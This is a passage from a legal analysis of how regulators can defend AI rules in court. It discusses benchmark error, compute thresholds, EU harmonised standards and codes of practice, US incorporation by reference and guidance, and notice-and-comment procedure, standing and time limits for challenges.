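Benchmarks try to measure capability directly, without inferring it from something else. But a score can be misleading if the questions have leaked into the model's training data, or if they test textbook knowledge when the danger comes from practical help. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* described the science of safety evaluation as still in its infancy, and a regulator would never make a rule if it waited for a perfect benchmark.

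*Baltimore Gas* helps such a regulator if the regulator follows the Commission's example by saying what the benchmark measures, what it leaves out and how large the error might be, and then explaining why the rule is sensible anyway. A regulator that presented an unreliable score as a precise measurement would lose much of its claim to deference, because the judge could no longer assume that it had considered the uncertainty.

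A rule that sets a limit on a test score can be careless if it ignores sampling error. Suppose a regulator bans the release of any model that scores above 60% on a benchmark of 200 questions about hazardous biology, and a model scores 62%. If the questions are a random sample of those the regulator could have asked, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the same model might well score 57% on a fresh set. The company would have a strong argument that the ban depended on luck. The regulator could use more questions, retest the model with new ones, or ban release only if the score is clearly above 60%.

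The regulator could also use the score to decide which models to examine more closely. A score above 60% could lead to a week of testing in which biologists try to get useful help from the model, and the regulator would base its decision on their findings. An unreliable benchmark is much easier to defend in this role than as the sole ground for a ban. In *Baltimore Gas*, it mattered that the doubtful figure was only one part of a larger assessment.

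The titanium dioxide case shows that a regulator can do nearly everything right and still lose because its experts ignored one factor that changed the result. For a benchmark, that factor is most likely to be leaked questions, so the record should include a check for them, such as comparing scores on published questions with scores on new ones. The record should also contain evidence that scores predict something beyond performance on the benchmark. The regulator could give volunteers a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one, and see whether those helped by high-scoring models do better than those helped by low-scoring ones. If there is time, an independent team should repeat the main result. If publishing the questions would compromise the test, the regulator can at least publish the method and let outside experts examine the rest in confidence.

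A court should not strike down the rule merely because an expert prefers another benchmark. French's caution about alternatives applies here, since almost every test is worse than some other in some respect. The regulator has to explain why it rejected the serious alternatives, but it does not have to prove that its choice was the best unless the act requires it.

### Evidence that ages within months

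Evidence about AI can go out of date while a regulator is still writing the rule. In 2024, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the most capable models had been trained with 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so the capabilities of models above a threshold of 10^26 were unknown. Developers have since trained models above that threshold. A regulator that still justified it on that ground would be relying on an outdated fact.

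Suppose a regulator tests models in January, proposes a threshold of 10^26 operations in April and plans to issue the final rule in December. In September a company releases a model that used 3 × 10^25 operations but is as dangerous as those above the threshold. A commenter points this out. *State Farm* and *Ohio v. EPA* suggest that the regulator must explain why the threshold still makes sense, though it need not start again. The new model might be an exception, or a lower threshold might cover hundreds of harmless models. If neither is true, the regulator should change the threshold.

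If the new model appears in January, after the final rule, an American court would normally ignore it and judge the regulator on the record it had in December. The company or its critics could then ask the regulator to amend the rule. The Indian Supreme Court, by contrast, used a paper published after the rule was made as evidence against the regulator. This makes some sense when the new evidence is the regulator's own and the rule has not yet taken effect. Judges shouldn't extend the idea to every later discovery, because AI rules could then be struck down before anyone had time to comply with them.

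The regulator can prepare for change by writing down its assumptions. It might state that it tested models released before 31 January, that it expects the compute needed for a given capability to halve each year, and that it intends the threshold to last two years. If dangerous models need about 10^26 operations at the start, the regulator could choose 5 × 10^25, knowing that this would cover some harmless models in the first year and miss some dangerous ones in the second. A judge can follow that reasoning without technical training. If compute needs then fall to a tenth in six months, it will be clear that the assumption was wrong and the threshold needs to change.

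A firm promise to review the rule also helps. The Indian government defended the dropped-call rule as an experiment that the regulator might review after six months. This did not persuade the Court, because the promise appeared only in an explanatory memorandum and applied only "if necessary". An AI regulator should put the review date in the rule itself and say what evidence it will collect by then. The rule could also require an earlier review after certain events, such as a model below the threshold showing dangerous capabilities in a test. Courts could then reasonably accept thinner evidence for a threshold that the regulator must justify again in a year than for one that might stay in force for a decade.

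## Private technical standards, codes and guidance

An AI regulator can avoid writing every test and threshold itself by adopting a standards body's document, approving a code that outside experts drafted, or publishing guidance that is not legally binding. This saves work and brings in expertise, but a developer that objects may struggle to find a decision that a court can review.

### From a request to a presumption

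The European Union relies on private standards more than the other systems discussed here. Since 1985 many of its product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without defining what level is appropriate.

The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

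1. The Commission sends a request to one or more European standards organisations, naming the legal provisions and a deadline. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, private bodies whose members are the national standards organisations.
2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, drafts the standard. Anyone may comment on the draft during a public enquiry. Commission officials attend meetings and explain the law, but they do not vote or draft.
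3. The Commission compares the finished standard with the Act and with its own request. If satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference, though not its text, in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

The presumption of conformity begins on the day the reference to the standard is published, as the European Commission (2026) noted in a decision on digital product passports. The presumption is valuable because the requirements are vague. A provider that follows a published standard on accuracy does not have to persuade an inspector that its accuracy is "appropriate", although the inspector may still try to prove that it is not. Proving compliance another way will usually cost more.

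National governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard after publication. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The Commission's own staff do the final check of AI standards, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should not interpret the law. The last requirement is hard to meet when the law uses words like "appropriate", because turning such a word into a test means interpreting it.

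The Commission refused to accept an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the AI Act's rules on quality management because the standard and the Act define "risk" in fundamentally different ways. ISO's management standards treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm. A company could manage risks to its own objectives well while its product treated job applicants unfairly.

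### Late standards and a new timetable

The Commission made its first request in May 2023. The European Files lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a revised one of August 2025. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

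According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had published the reference of the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, on quality management for providers of high-risk systems. An update two days later to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the other standards as still under development.

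The Act's main duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education were due to apply in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It gives the delay in CEN and CENELEC's standards as one reason, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. The two bodies had no power to postpone the duties themselves, but their missed deadlines helped persuade the legislature to do so.

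As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, in an implementing act, which is a binding measure for applying an EU law uniformly. Following them gives the same presumption as following a harmonised standard. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, the Commission must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, or produced something that does not comply with the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, with none expected "within a reasonable period", as set out on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

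The missed deadlines satisfy the first condition. The second is easier to dispute, because a committee that is still working can always say that its standard is nearly ready. In any case, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use Article 41. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This is understandable, since the Commission would need many more technical staff to write ten standards itself. But guidance helps providers less, because it gives no presumption of compliance.

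As of October 2026, the Commission could not use Article 41 for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because it had not requested any standards for them.

### When a private document becomes EU law

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the Court of Justice had to decide the legal status of a harmonised standard. A builder had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin, and pyrite in the stone swelled and cracked the building. The builder sued under Irish sale-of-goods law, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for that kind of stone.

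The Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard, despite Irish Asphalt's objection that a private body had written it. It reasoned that such a standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. The Commission had also requested the standard and monitored its development, and the standard had legal effects only because of an EU directive.

The Court also held that the presumption of compliance did not settle the builder's claim. The presumption helped stone move freely between member states, but an Irish judge still had to decide whether the stone was good enough under the contract. A hospital that bought a faulty diagnostic system could presumably still sue the seller, even if the system met every AI standard.

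*James Elliott* concerned the meaning of a standard, and the Court did not explain how one could be annulled. The safest act to challenge is probably the Commission's decision to publish the standard's reference, because that is clearly an act of an EU institution. A challenger could argue that the standard does not meet the Act's requirements and that the Commission should have noticed.

People should be able to read a standard that is part of the law, but CEN's members sell their standards and CEN claims copyright in them. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free copies of four standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect CEN's commercial interests. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal in 2024, holding that an overriding public interest justified disclosure. It did not decide whether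 copyright can protect a standard. The European Commission (2024) has since cited the judgment in its decisions, including one on standards for sterile medical products.

The Commission reads the 2024 judgment as applying only after publication in the Official Journal. Drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not yet law, so in its view they remain confidential. This is a fair reading, but it gives the public a right to a free copy only when it is too late to influence the text.

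Some laws refer to standards that the EU never requested. The Tobacco Products Directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them by methods set by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Those methods use a machine that leaves tiny holes in the filter uncovered, while smokers tend to cover them with their fingers and lips. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation, Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, argued that smokers therefore inhale far more than the limits allow.

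The Court of Justice upheld the directive in 2022, but held that the ISO methods could not bind the general public because the Official Journal had not published them. They could bind tobacco companies, which could obtain them from national standards bodies. The Dutch court therefore had to decide for itself whether the measuring method protected health as the directive required. This ruling would do little for an AI developer, which can buy the standard, but it might help a consumer group. If an AI law relied on an unpublished benchmark that ignored how people use chatbots, the group could argue that the benchmark did not bind it.

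### How much the EU may hand over

The EU's limits on delegation to outside bodies come from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a predecessor of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a fund that kept down the price of imported scrap metal. The bodies billed Meroni, an Italian steel company, for its share. The Court annulled the High Authority's decision enforcing payment.

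The Court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if it could supervise their use against objective criteria. The High Authority could not delegate a wide discretion to make economic policy, because that would transfer responsibility to a body the treaty had not designated. The private bodies were also bound by duties that the High Authority itself owed, such as giving reasons for a decision.

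The Court applied these limits more generously in 2014, when the United Kingdom challenged the EU's rules on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). The rules let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban the practice in an emergency, and the United Kingdom argued that this gave an agency too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because the agency could use it only against a serious threat to markets or financial stability that national regulators had not dealt with adequately. The agency had to consult other bodies and review its measures regularly. The Court also noted that the EU legislature had created this agency, whereas the bodies in *Meroni* were private.

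CEN and CENELEC are private, which makes them closer to the bodies in *Meroni*. The Commission's best argument is that it has delegated very little, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission publishes its reference, and even then providers can choose not to follow it. This argument is convincing for a standard on record-keeping but less so for one on bias, which may have to set how much more often a hiring tool can wrongly reject women than men. Experts can measure that difference, but how much of it to tolerate is a political choice.

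The Commission weakened its case in its reply to the Ombudsman. It accepted that it must monitor the work in detail, as *James Elliott* requires, but said it may not interfere with the technical content if a standard follows the correct procedure and meets the law's essential requirements. For bias, the technical content and the level of protection are almost the same thing. If the Commission left both to JTC 21 and checked only that the bias test was clear and reproducible, a challenge based on *Meroni* would be much stronger.

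### Incorporation by reference in the United States

An American agency can make a private standard binding by citing it in a regulation, which is called incorporation by reference. The standard becomes law even though the Federal Register, the government's official journal, does not print its text. The material must be "reasonably available" to the people it affects, and the Director of the Federal Register must approve each incorporation. Under part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency must also summarise the standard and explain how people can obtain it. Sometimes they have to buy a copy or visit an office to read one. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org, which brought the European case, could post incorporated standards online for free because its non-commercial copying was fair use.

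Part 51 limits each incorporation to the edition the Director approved. If the standards body issues a new edition, the old one remains the law until the agency amends its regulation. Otherwise a private committee could change people's legal duties without notice and comment or any decision by an official.

This protection has a serious drawback in a field that changes quickly. Suppose a regulation requires developers to use the third edition of a benchmark for hazardous biology. If the questions leak into training data and the standards body replaces them in a fourth edition, developers must keep using a test known to be compromised until the agency finishes a new rule. Some American workplace-safety rules still cite private standards from the 1960s.

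Canada is more permissive. Since 2015 its federal regulators have generally been able to adopt an outside body's document along with any later changes to it, provided they keep it accessible. This keeps the rules from relying on an outdated version, but developers then have to follow that body's work as closely as they follow the law.

The US Food and Drug Administration avoids the problem for medical devices by publishing a list of standards it recognises. A manufacturer can declare that its device meets a listed standard instead of submitting some of its own evidence. Because the standards are voluntary, the agency can add a new edition to the list without amending a regulation. An AI statute could create a similar list for safety tests. It would work much like the EU's presumption, except that the regulator could recognise a standard without first asking a standards body to write one.

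### Private bodies under the US Constitution

The US Constitution also limits what private bodies may decide. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners fix working hours for the whole industry. It objected particularly to some companies regulating their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

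*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) follows the later case. The challengers objected both to Congress's grant of power to the FCC and to the FCC's use of a private company to run the universal service fund. Each quarter the company estimates the fund's costs, and its figures take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The Supreme Court found no unlawful delegation to the company, because the company may not make policy, must follow the FCC's rules and only gives advice that the FCC can change. The Court also rejected a lower court's theory that the grant of power and the use of a private company could together be unconstitutional even if each was lawful alone.

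A private body's role is therefore safest from legal challenge if a public official can change its work. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a horse-racing statute because the Federal Trade Commission could check a private authority's rules only for consistency with the statute and could not change rules it considered unwise. Congress amended the statute within weeks to let the commission modify the rules, and another appeals court then upheld the amended statute.

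An AI statute that relied on a private safety institute would need a similar power. The July FRONTIER bill looks safe on this point, because its private verification organisations would assess developers while the Under Secretary made the rules. It would be less secure if the organisations could set their own pass marks and officials could only accept them. The European Commission is in roughly that position with harmonised standards, which it can reject but not rewrite. Unlike the racehorse owners, who had to comply, a provider can choose not to follow a European standard.

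### Who writes the standards

The main argument for private drafting is that companies know how their systems work and what a test would cost. Standards bodies also work by consensus, so the people who must follow a standard have usually agreed that it is workable. Companies that sell in many countries would rather meet one international standard than many national ones. The history of JTC 21 does not support the claim, often made by supporters, that private bodies are faster than governments.

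The main objection is that companies will write rules that suit themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large technology firms dominated AI standards and that outsiders could not check this. The European Commission had already defended the process in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), pointing out that the standards bodies' code of conduct includes transparency. The same code bars participants who use other members' remarks outside the official minutes from revealing who those members are or whom they work for.

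The Commission answered the complaint about dominance with a survey from March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But the Commission holds no official figures, and the committee's membership list does not show employers. "Independents" is also a doubtful category, since a freelance consultant may have large technology firms as clients. The survey also counts experts without measuring their influence, and a company that can pay three engineers to attend every meeting for two years will influence a text more than three academics who attend when they can.

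Public money reduces this imbalance a little. The EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. These grants cover standards of every kind, not just AI, but ANEC still has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. An association of small businesses also chairs the group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, so large companies do not control everything.

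In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of their work was meaningful. But she encouraged it to press them for more transparency and made several suggestions.

She was probably right about the Commission's conduct, but a final review is better at finding unclear requirements than lax ones. An official can tell from the text that a test is not reproducible, but needs evidence about how systems perform to tell that its pass mark is too low, and most of that evidence belongs to the companies. Publishing the names of the experts' employers and clients would take little effort and would help reviewers decide where to look hardest. Requiring JTC 21 to explain each important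 number in writing would help even more, for the same reasons that courts demand explanations from regulators.

### A voluntary code with consequences

The EU is relying on a code of practice instead of standards for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Most leading developers signed it, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

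The code is voluntary and has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The Digital Omnibus confirms that following the code gives no presumption of compliance. The original AI Act let the Commission make a code generally valid across the EU by an implementing act. The Omnibus removed that power, and the Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. A developer may find an assessment harder to challenge in court than an implementing act, because an implementing act is binding.

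Even so, a developer that ignores the code takes a risk. Article 53(4) of the Act lets providers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and requires those that follow neither a code nor a harmonised standard to show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying. When setting a fine, the Commission must also take into account any commitments a provider has made under a code. These provisions matter more now that the Commission can enforce the rules on models, a power it has had since August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

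Lawyers have begun to interpret the code as if it were a statute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. The code requires a developer to allocate four kinds of responsibility: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report interprets these words by their ordinary meaning, context and purpose, as EU judges interpret legislation, and ends with a detailed checklist. The checklist is not binding, but a compliance officer who expects the Commission to use it will probably work through every item, even though the Act never mentions the four responsibilities.

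Voluntary documents can acquire force in other ways too. Under some EU product laws, a manufacturer may certify its own product, without an outside assessor, if it has applied harmonised standards. The Digital Omnibus lets makers of products with high-risk AI use that option only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A company that does not do so must pay for an outside assessment, even though the standards are voluntary. In Britain, if an employer on trial for a health and safety offence did not follow a relevant approved code, it must prove that it met its duty in some other way. Customers and insurers can also make a standard binding by writing it into their contracts, without a regulator's involvement.

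### When courts review codes and guidance

British courts will review guidance, but only for certain legal errors. The leading case is *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021), about a scheme that lets people ask the police whether someone in contact with a child has a record of child sexual offences. A convicted offender argued that the Home Secretary's guidance was unlawful because it did not do enough to ensure the police consulted him before disclosing his record. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected his claim. Guidance is unlawful if it tells people to do something unlawful. It can also be unlawful if it misstates the law or leaves something out, but only if the minister had a duty to give accurate advice or claimed to give a full account. A minister has no general duty to publish guidance that prevents every mistake.

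A British AI regulator therefore has considerable freedom in writing guidance. If an act required a doctor to check every AI diagnosis, guidance telling hospitals to check one in ten would be unlawful. Guidance that left out the duty would usually be lawful unless it was presented as a full list of what a hospital had to do, so a cautious regulator will avoid calling any document a complete guide.

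In the EU, nobody can bring a direct action to annul a document that has no binding effects, but a national court can ask the Court of Justice whether the document is valid. This happened in *FBF v ACPR* (C-911/19), decided in 2021. The European Banking Authority had issued guidelines on how banks should design and supervise retail products. National regulators had to make every effort to comply or explain why they would not, and the French regulator announced that it would comply. The French banking federation challenged that announcement in a French court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the guidelines were valid. The Court held that it must check strictly whether an agency has stayed within the powers the legislature gave it, because the agency could otherwise extend its own powers by issuing guidelines. It found that these guidelines were within the Authority's powers.

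This route may not help the developer of a general-purpose model, because the Commission enforces the rules for these models itself and there may be no national decision to challenge. The developer would probably have to wait for a fine and contest it in the EU's General Court, where the developer could argue that the Act, not the code or any checklist, determines its obligations.

American agencies have a stronger motive to issue guidance, because it lets them avoid notice and comment. The Administrative Procedure Act requires that procedure for legislative rules, which create new duties, but exempts interpretive rules, which explain existing duties, and general statements of policy. Judges do not rely on the agency's label when deciding which kind of rule it has issued. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court set aside guidance on monitoring air pollution because the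 agency treated it as binding in practice, although the agency had stated in the last paragraph that the guidance created no legal rights or duties.

The most useful American case for AI thresholds is *Hoctor v. USDA* (1996). A regulation required dealers in exotic animals to keep the animals in structures strong enough to contain them. In an internal memorandum, the Department of Agriculture told its inspectors that dangerous animals needed a perimeter fence at least eight feet high. The department penalised Patrick Hoctor, an Indiana dealer with lions and tigers, because his fence was only six feet high. A federal appeals court ruled for Hoctor. Judge Posner explained that nobody could derive eight feet from the regulation by interpreting it, since seven and a half or nine would have served equally well. Choosing such a number is legislation, so the department should have used notice and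 comment.

A threshold of 10^26 operations closely resembles the eight-foot fence. If an act imposed duties on "frontier models" and a regulator announced the threshold in guidance, a developer could argue that interpreting the term cannot yield 10^26 rather than 9 × 10^25. Even if a judge accepted the guidance as interpretive, it would not bind the developer, and since *Loper Bright* a court would give the regulator's reading only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

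*Hoctor*'s weakness is that it can discourage openness. Inspectors need some idea of how high a fence should be, and an agency that cannot publish its number without a long procedure may keep using it privately. A regulator can avoid this by stating in guidance that it will normally investigate models above 10^26 operations first, and that a developer may still show its model is not at the frontier. Such guidance is much easier to defend as policy, provided that the regulator's staff are really willing to be persuaded.

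## Procedural faults, timing and remedies

A regulator has to make a rule if it wants its threshold to bind developers. It can lose in court over how it made the rule, even if nobody disputes its power or its evidence. Most procedural faults come from haste or secrecy, and an AI regulator will have reasons to act quickly and to withhold information.

### How long an American rule takes

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give notice of a proposed rule, take public comments, and state its reasons when it issues the final rule. Important rules also go to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews their costs and benefits before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it publishes the final version. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* give how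 long these steps usually take.

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| White House review of the proposal | Up to 90 days |
| Public comment | 30 to 60 days, or as long as 180 for a complex rule |
| Answering comments and writing the final rule | No fixed limit |
| White House review of the final rule | Up to 90 days |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 30 to 60 days |

With a 60-day comment period and the longest White House reviews, an agency needs 240 days to issue a final rule, plus the time it takes to draft the rule and answer comments. The U.S. House of Representatives' July FRONTIER bill allows 180 days for its main rules but still requires each to follow section 553. The regulator could just meet that deadline by spending 70 days on the draft, 30 on taking comments, 50 on answering them and 30 on two short reviews. That would give a new office ten weeks to hire experts and draft its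 first three sets of rules.

Mark and Scher argue that a short statutory deadline implicitly exempts a rule from White House review. But the executive order that governs these reviews directs an agency with a legal deadline to notify OIRA early and leave it enough time to review the rule. The White House would probably speed up its review. A court will not strike down a rule for missing this review, because the order creates no rights that a developer can enforce.

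Skipping the comment stage is far more serious, because a statute requires it. Courts normally set aside a rule if the agency wrongly skipped this stage, though they ignore errors that made no difference. A challenger should therefore be ready to say what it would have told the agency.

The final rule must also be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that a reasonable reader could have seen the change coming. If a regulator proposes a threshold of 10^26 operations and then adopts a capability test it never mentioned, it will probably have to invite comments again. It can reduce that risk by proposing a range of thresholds and asking about alternatives from the start.

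Reporting duties can need a further approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which applies when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. The Act still applies if a general rule covers only six large developers, because the White House's regulations treat any reporting duty in such a rule as covering at least ten. Mark and Scher say the process takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268. The 60-day difference matches the length of the final review. An agency can do much of this alongside notice and comment. If it never gets the approval, the rule remains valid, but nobody can be penalised for failing to send the report, which would seriously weaken an AI statute that relies mainly on reports.

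### Skipping comment for good cause

Section 553 lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause" if the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The July FRONTIER bill leaves this exception available because it is part of section 553.

Judges interpret the good-cause exception to public comment narrowly. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), a federal appeals court accepted that the government could skip comment on rules for revoking the licences of pilots it considered security threats, although it made those rules more than a year after the attacks of September 2001. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the same court rejected an emergency rule that let a struggling manufacturer pay a penalty and keep selling engines that broke a pollution limit, because the only emergency was the company's own failure to develop a compliant engine in time.

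A deadline set by Congress is a weak excuse for skipping public comment. Around 1980, several appeals courts considered whether a tight deadline allowed the EPA to publish lists of polluted areas without prior comment, and most held that it did not. An AI regulator would have a better case if tests unexpectedly showed that models just below its threshold could help someone make a pathogen, but its case would be poor if it had already known about the problem for a year.

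An agency can also issue an interim final rule, which takes effect first and is opened to comment afterwards. The Commerce Department issued one on advanced chips and remote access to computing power in November 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Congress has exempted export controls from notice and comment, but other agencies need good cause to issue an interim rule. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court held that comments on an interim rule can support the final rule that replaces it, provided the interim rule gave the public the same information as an ordinary proposal.

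Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this procedure. A full exemption seems excessive, since outsiders often know things about a model that the regulator doesn't. Congress could instead let the regulator quickly set an interim threshold that expires after a year unless the regulator completes notice and comment.

### Evidence that commenters cannot see

People cannot usefully comment on a technical rule without seeing the data behind it. The leading American case is *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977). To prevent botulism, the Food and Drug Administration required processors of smoked fish to heat it to temperatures that depended on its salt content. Nova Scotia, which smoked whitefish, said the required heat would ruin its product. The agency had not shown the industry the scientific studies it relied on, and it never answered the claim that the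 rule would make whitefish unsaleable. The appeals court refused to enforce the rule against the company, reasoning that hiding the basic data was much like refusing comments altogether.

In the later case *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the Federal Communications Commission had relied on staff studies of radio interference from broadband over power lines, but published them with passages blacked out. A federal appeals court ordered it to release the missing passages for comment. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote separately that section 553 mentions no duty to disclose data. His reading of the text is reasonable, and the Supreme Court, where he now sits, could one day adopt it. Until then, a regulator that withholds important data takes a large risk.

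An English case is even closer to AI testing. The body that advises the health service on medicines used a spreadsheet model to decide that an Alzheimer's drug was not worth its cost for some patients. It gave the manufacturer, Eisai, a version the company could read but not run. In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that this was unfair because Eisai could not test how different assumptions changed the results. A developer that receives its scores on a safety test but cannot run the test could make much the same complaint.

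The July FRONTIER bill would give the regulator plenty of evidence that it could not easily publish. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from their public reports but must send the Under Secretary the full versions. Only officials who need to see incident reports may read them, and assessments by verification organisations are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The bill lets a developer see everything the Secretary of Commerce relied on in issuing an emergency order against a particular model, but it has no equivalent for rules. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold because of three companies' confidential test results, a fourth company would have no clear right to see them.

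The regulator can publish combined results with the companies' names removed, but with so few frontier developers, competitors may still guess which results belong to which company. It could also let outside lawyers and experts read the data under a protective order, which requires them to keep it secret, as the Federal Communications Commission often does with commercial information. Protective orders work less well for classified evidence about weapons. A judge may be able to read such evidence in private, but most commenters will never see it, so the regulator should make sure the evidence it can publish is enough to justify the rule.

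### Consulting before deciding

British regulators have no general duty to consult the public on their rules. A duty to consult usually comes from the enabling act, or from the regulator's promise or settled practice of consulting. A regulator that has to consult must do so while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow enough time, and consider the responses conscientiously.

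The UK Supreme Court endorsed these requirements in *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014). The government had cut councils' funding for council tax relief for poor households. Haringey, a London council, proposed to pass the shortfall on to claimants of working age. Its consultation papers implied that it had no other choice, although it could have raised council tax, cut other services or used its reserves. The Court held the consultation unlawful because Haringey should have mentioned these options and explained briefly why it had rejected them.

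A British AI regulator with six months to set a threshold would do well to publish a short paper in the first month and ask for comments on whether to use compute, capability tests or both. Developers could then point out a flaw in the tests before the regulator had paid for them, which would improve the rule. With the deadline so close, the regulator might be tempted to spend five months on testing and drafting before it consults, but it would then have no time to change anything.

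Failing to consult one group does not always invalidate a rule for everyone. A British minister had to consult farming organisations before making an order that set up a training board for their industry, but the letter to the Mushroom Growers' Association never arrived. In 1972 a court held that the order did not bind the association's members but still bound everyone the minister had properly consulted. This approach suits a training scheme better than a safety rule, since excusing one developer from a safety test could leave the most dangerous model untested.

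### Who can sue, and for how long

A developer that has to obey an American rule can nearly always challenge it, but a campaign group that thinks the rule too weak will find this much harder. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected anti-abortion doctors' challenge to looser rules on an abortion drug, because the rules did not require the doctors to do anything and had not injured them. A group that wanted a lower compute threshold would face the same objection unless it could identify a member whom the higher threshold was likely to harm.

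Most challenges to federal rules must begin within six years. In *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this period starts when the rule injures the person suing. Two trade associations in North Dakota had sued in 2021 over a 2011 rule on debit-card fees. When the government replied that they were too late, they added Corner Post, a truck stop, as a plaintiff. Its claim was in time because it had opened only in 2018. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, relied on the ordinary meaning of the statute, under which a claim "accrues" only once someone can bring it. Justice Jackson replied in dissent that no rule would ever be safe, because an industry could always find or create a new company to challenge it.

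Jackson's worry applies strongly to AI, where new companies appear all the time. A developer that first crossed a threshold in 2033 could challenge a 2027 rule until 2039, and since *Loper Bright* the judge would not have to defer to the regulator's reading of the act. Many thresholds set in 2027 will be obsolete by then, but definitions and licensing rules may last longer. Congress can prevent late challenges by setting a shorter deadline. The Clean Air Act, for example, usually allows 60 days from publication, with an exception for grounds that arise later. The July FRONTIER bill sets no special deadline for challenging regulations.

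The act restricts challenges to emergency orders. A provisional order can stop a developer from using a model for up to 45 days, and no court may review it, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary issues a final order. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse instead, the developer may never get a ruling on whether it was lawful under the act.

English courts are stricter about deadlines and more relaxed about who may sue. A claimant must file promptly, and within three months at most, but needs only a "sufficient interest" in the matter. Charities such as Public Law Project and Liberty can therefore challenge rules that mostly affect other people.

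Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, governments and EU institutions can always challenge an EU rule, but a company must normally show that the rule concerns it directly and individually. The Court of Justice has interpreted "individually" very narrowly since *Plaumann* (1963), in which an importer of clementines failed because anyone could import clementines. Since 2009 companies have been able to challenge a delegated act without showing individual concern, provided it affects them directly and needs no further implementing measures.

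A developer already above a new AI Act threshold would have a good argument that its duties follow directly from the delegated act, so it can challenge the act itself. The Commission might reply that the developer should wait and challenge a later decision about its own model. The developer has two months to sue, plus a few weeks under the court's rules, so it cannot safely wait. If it clearly could have sued and did not, a national court will not let it challenge the rule later. Consumer groups can rarely sue in the EU courts and usually have to find a national case in which to raise the point.

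### Invalidity as a defence

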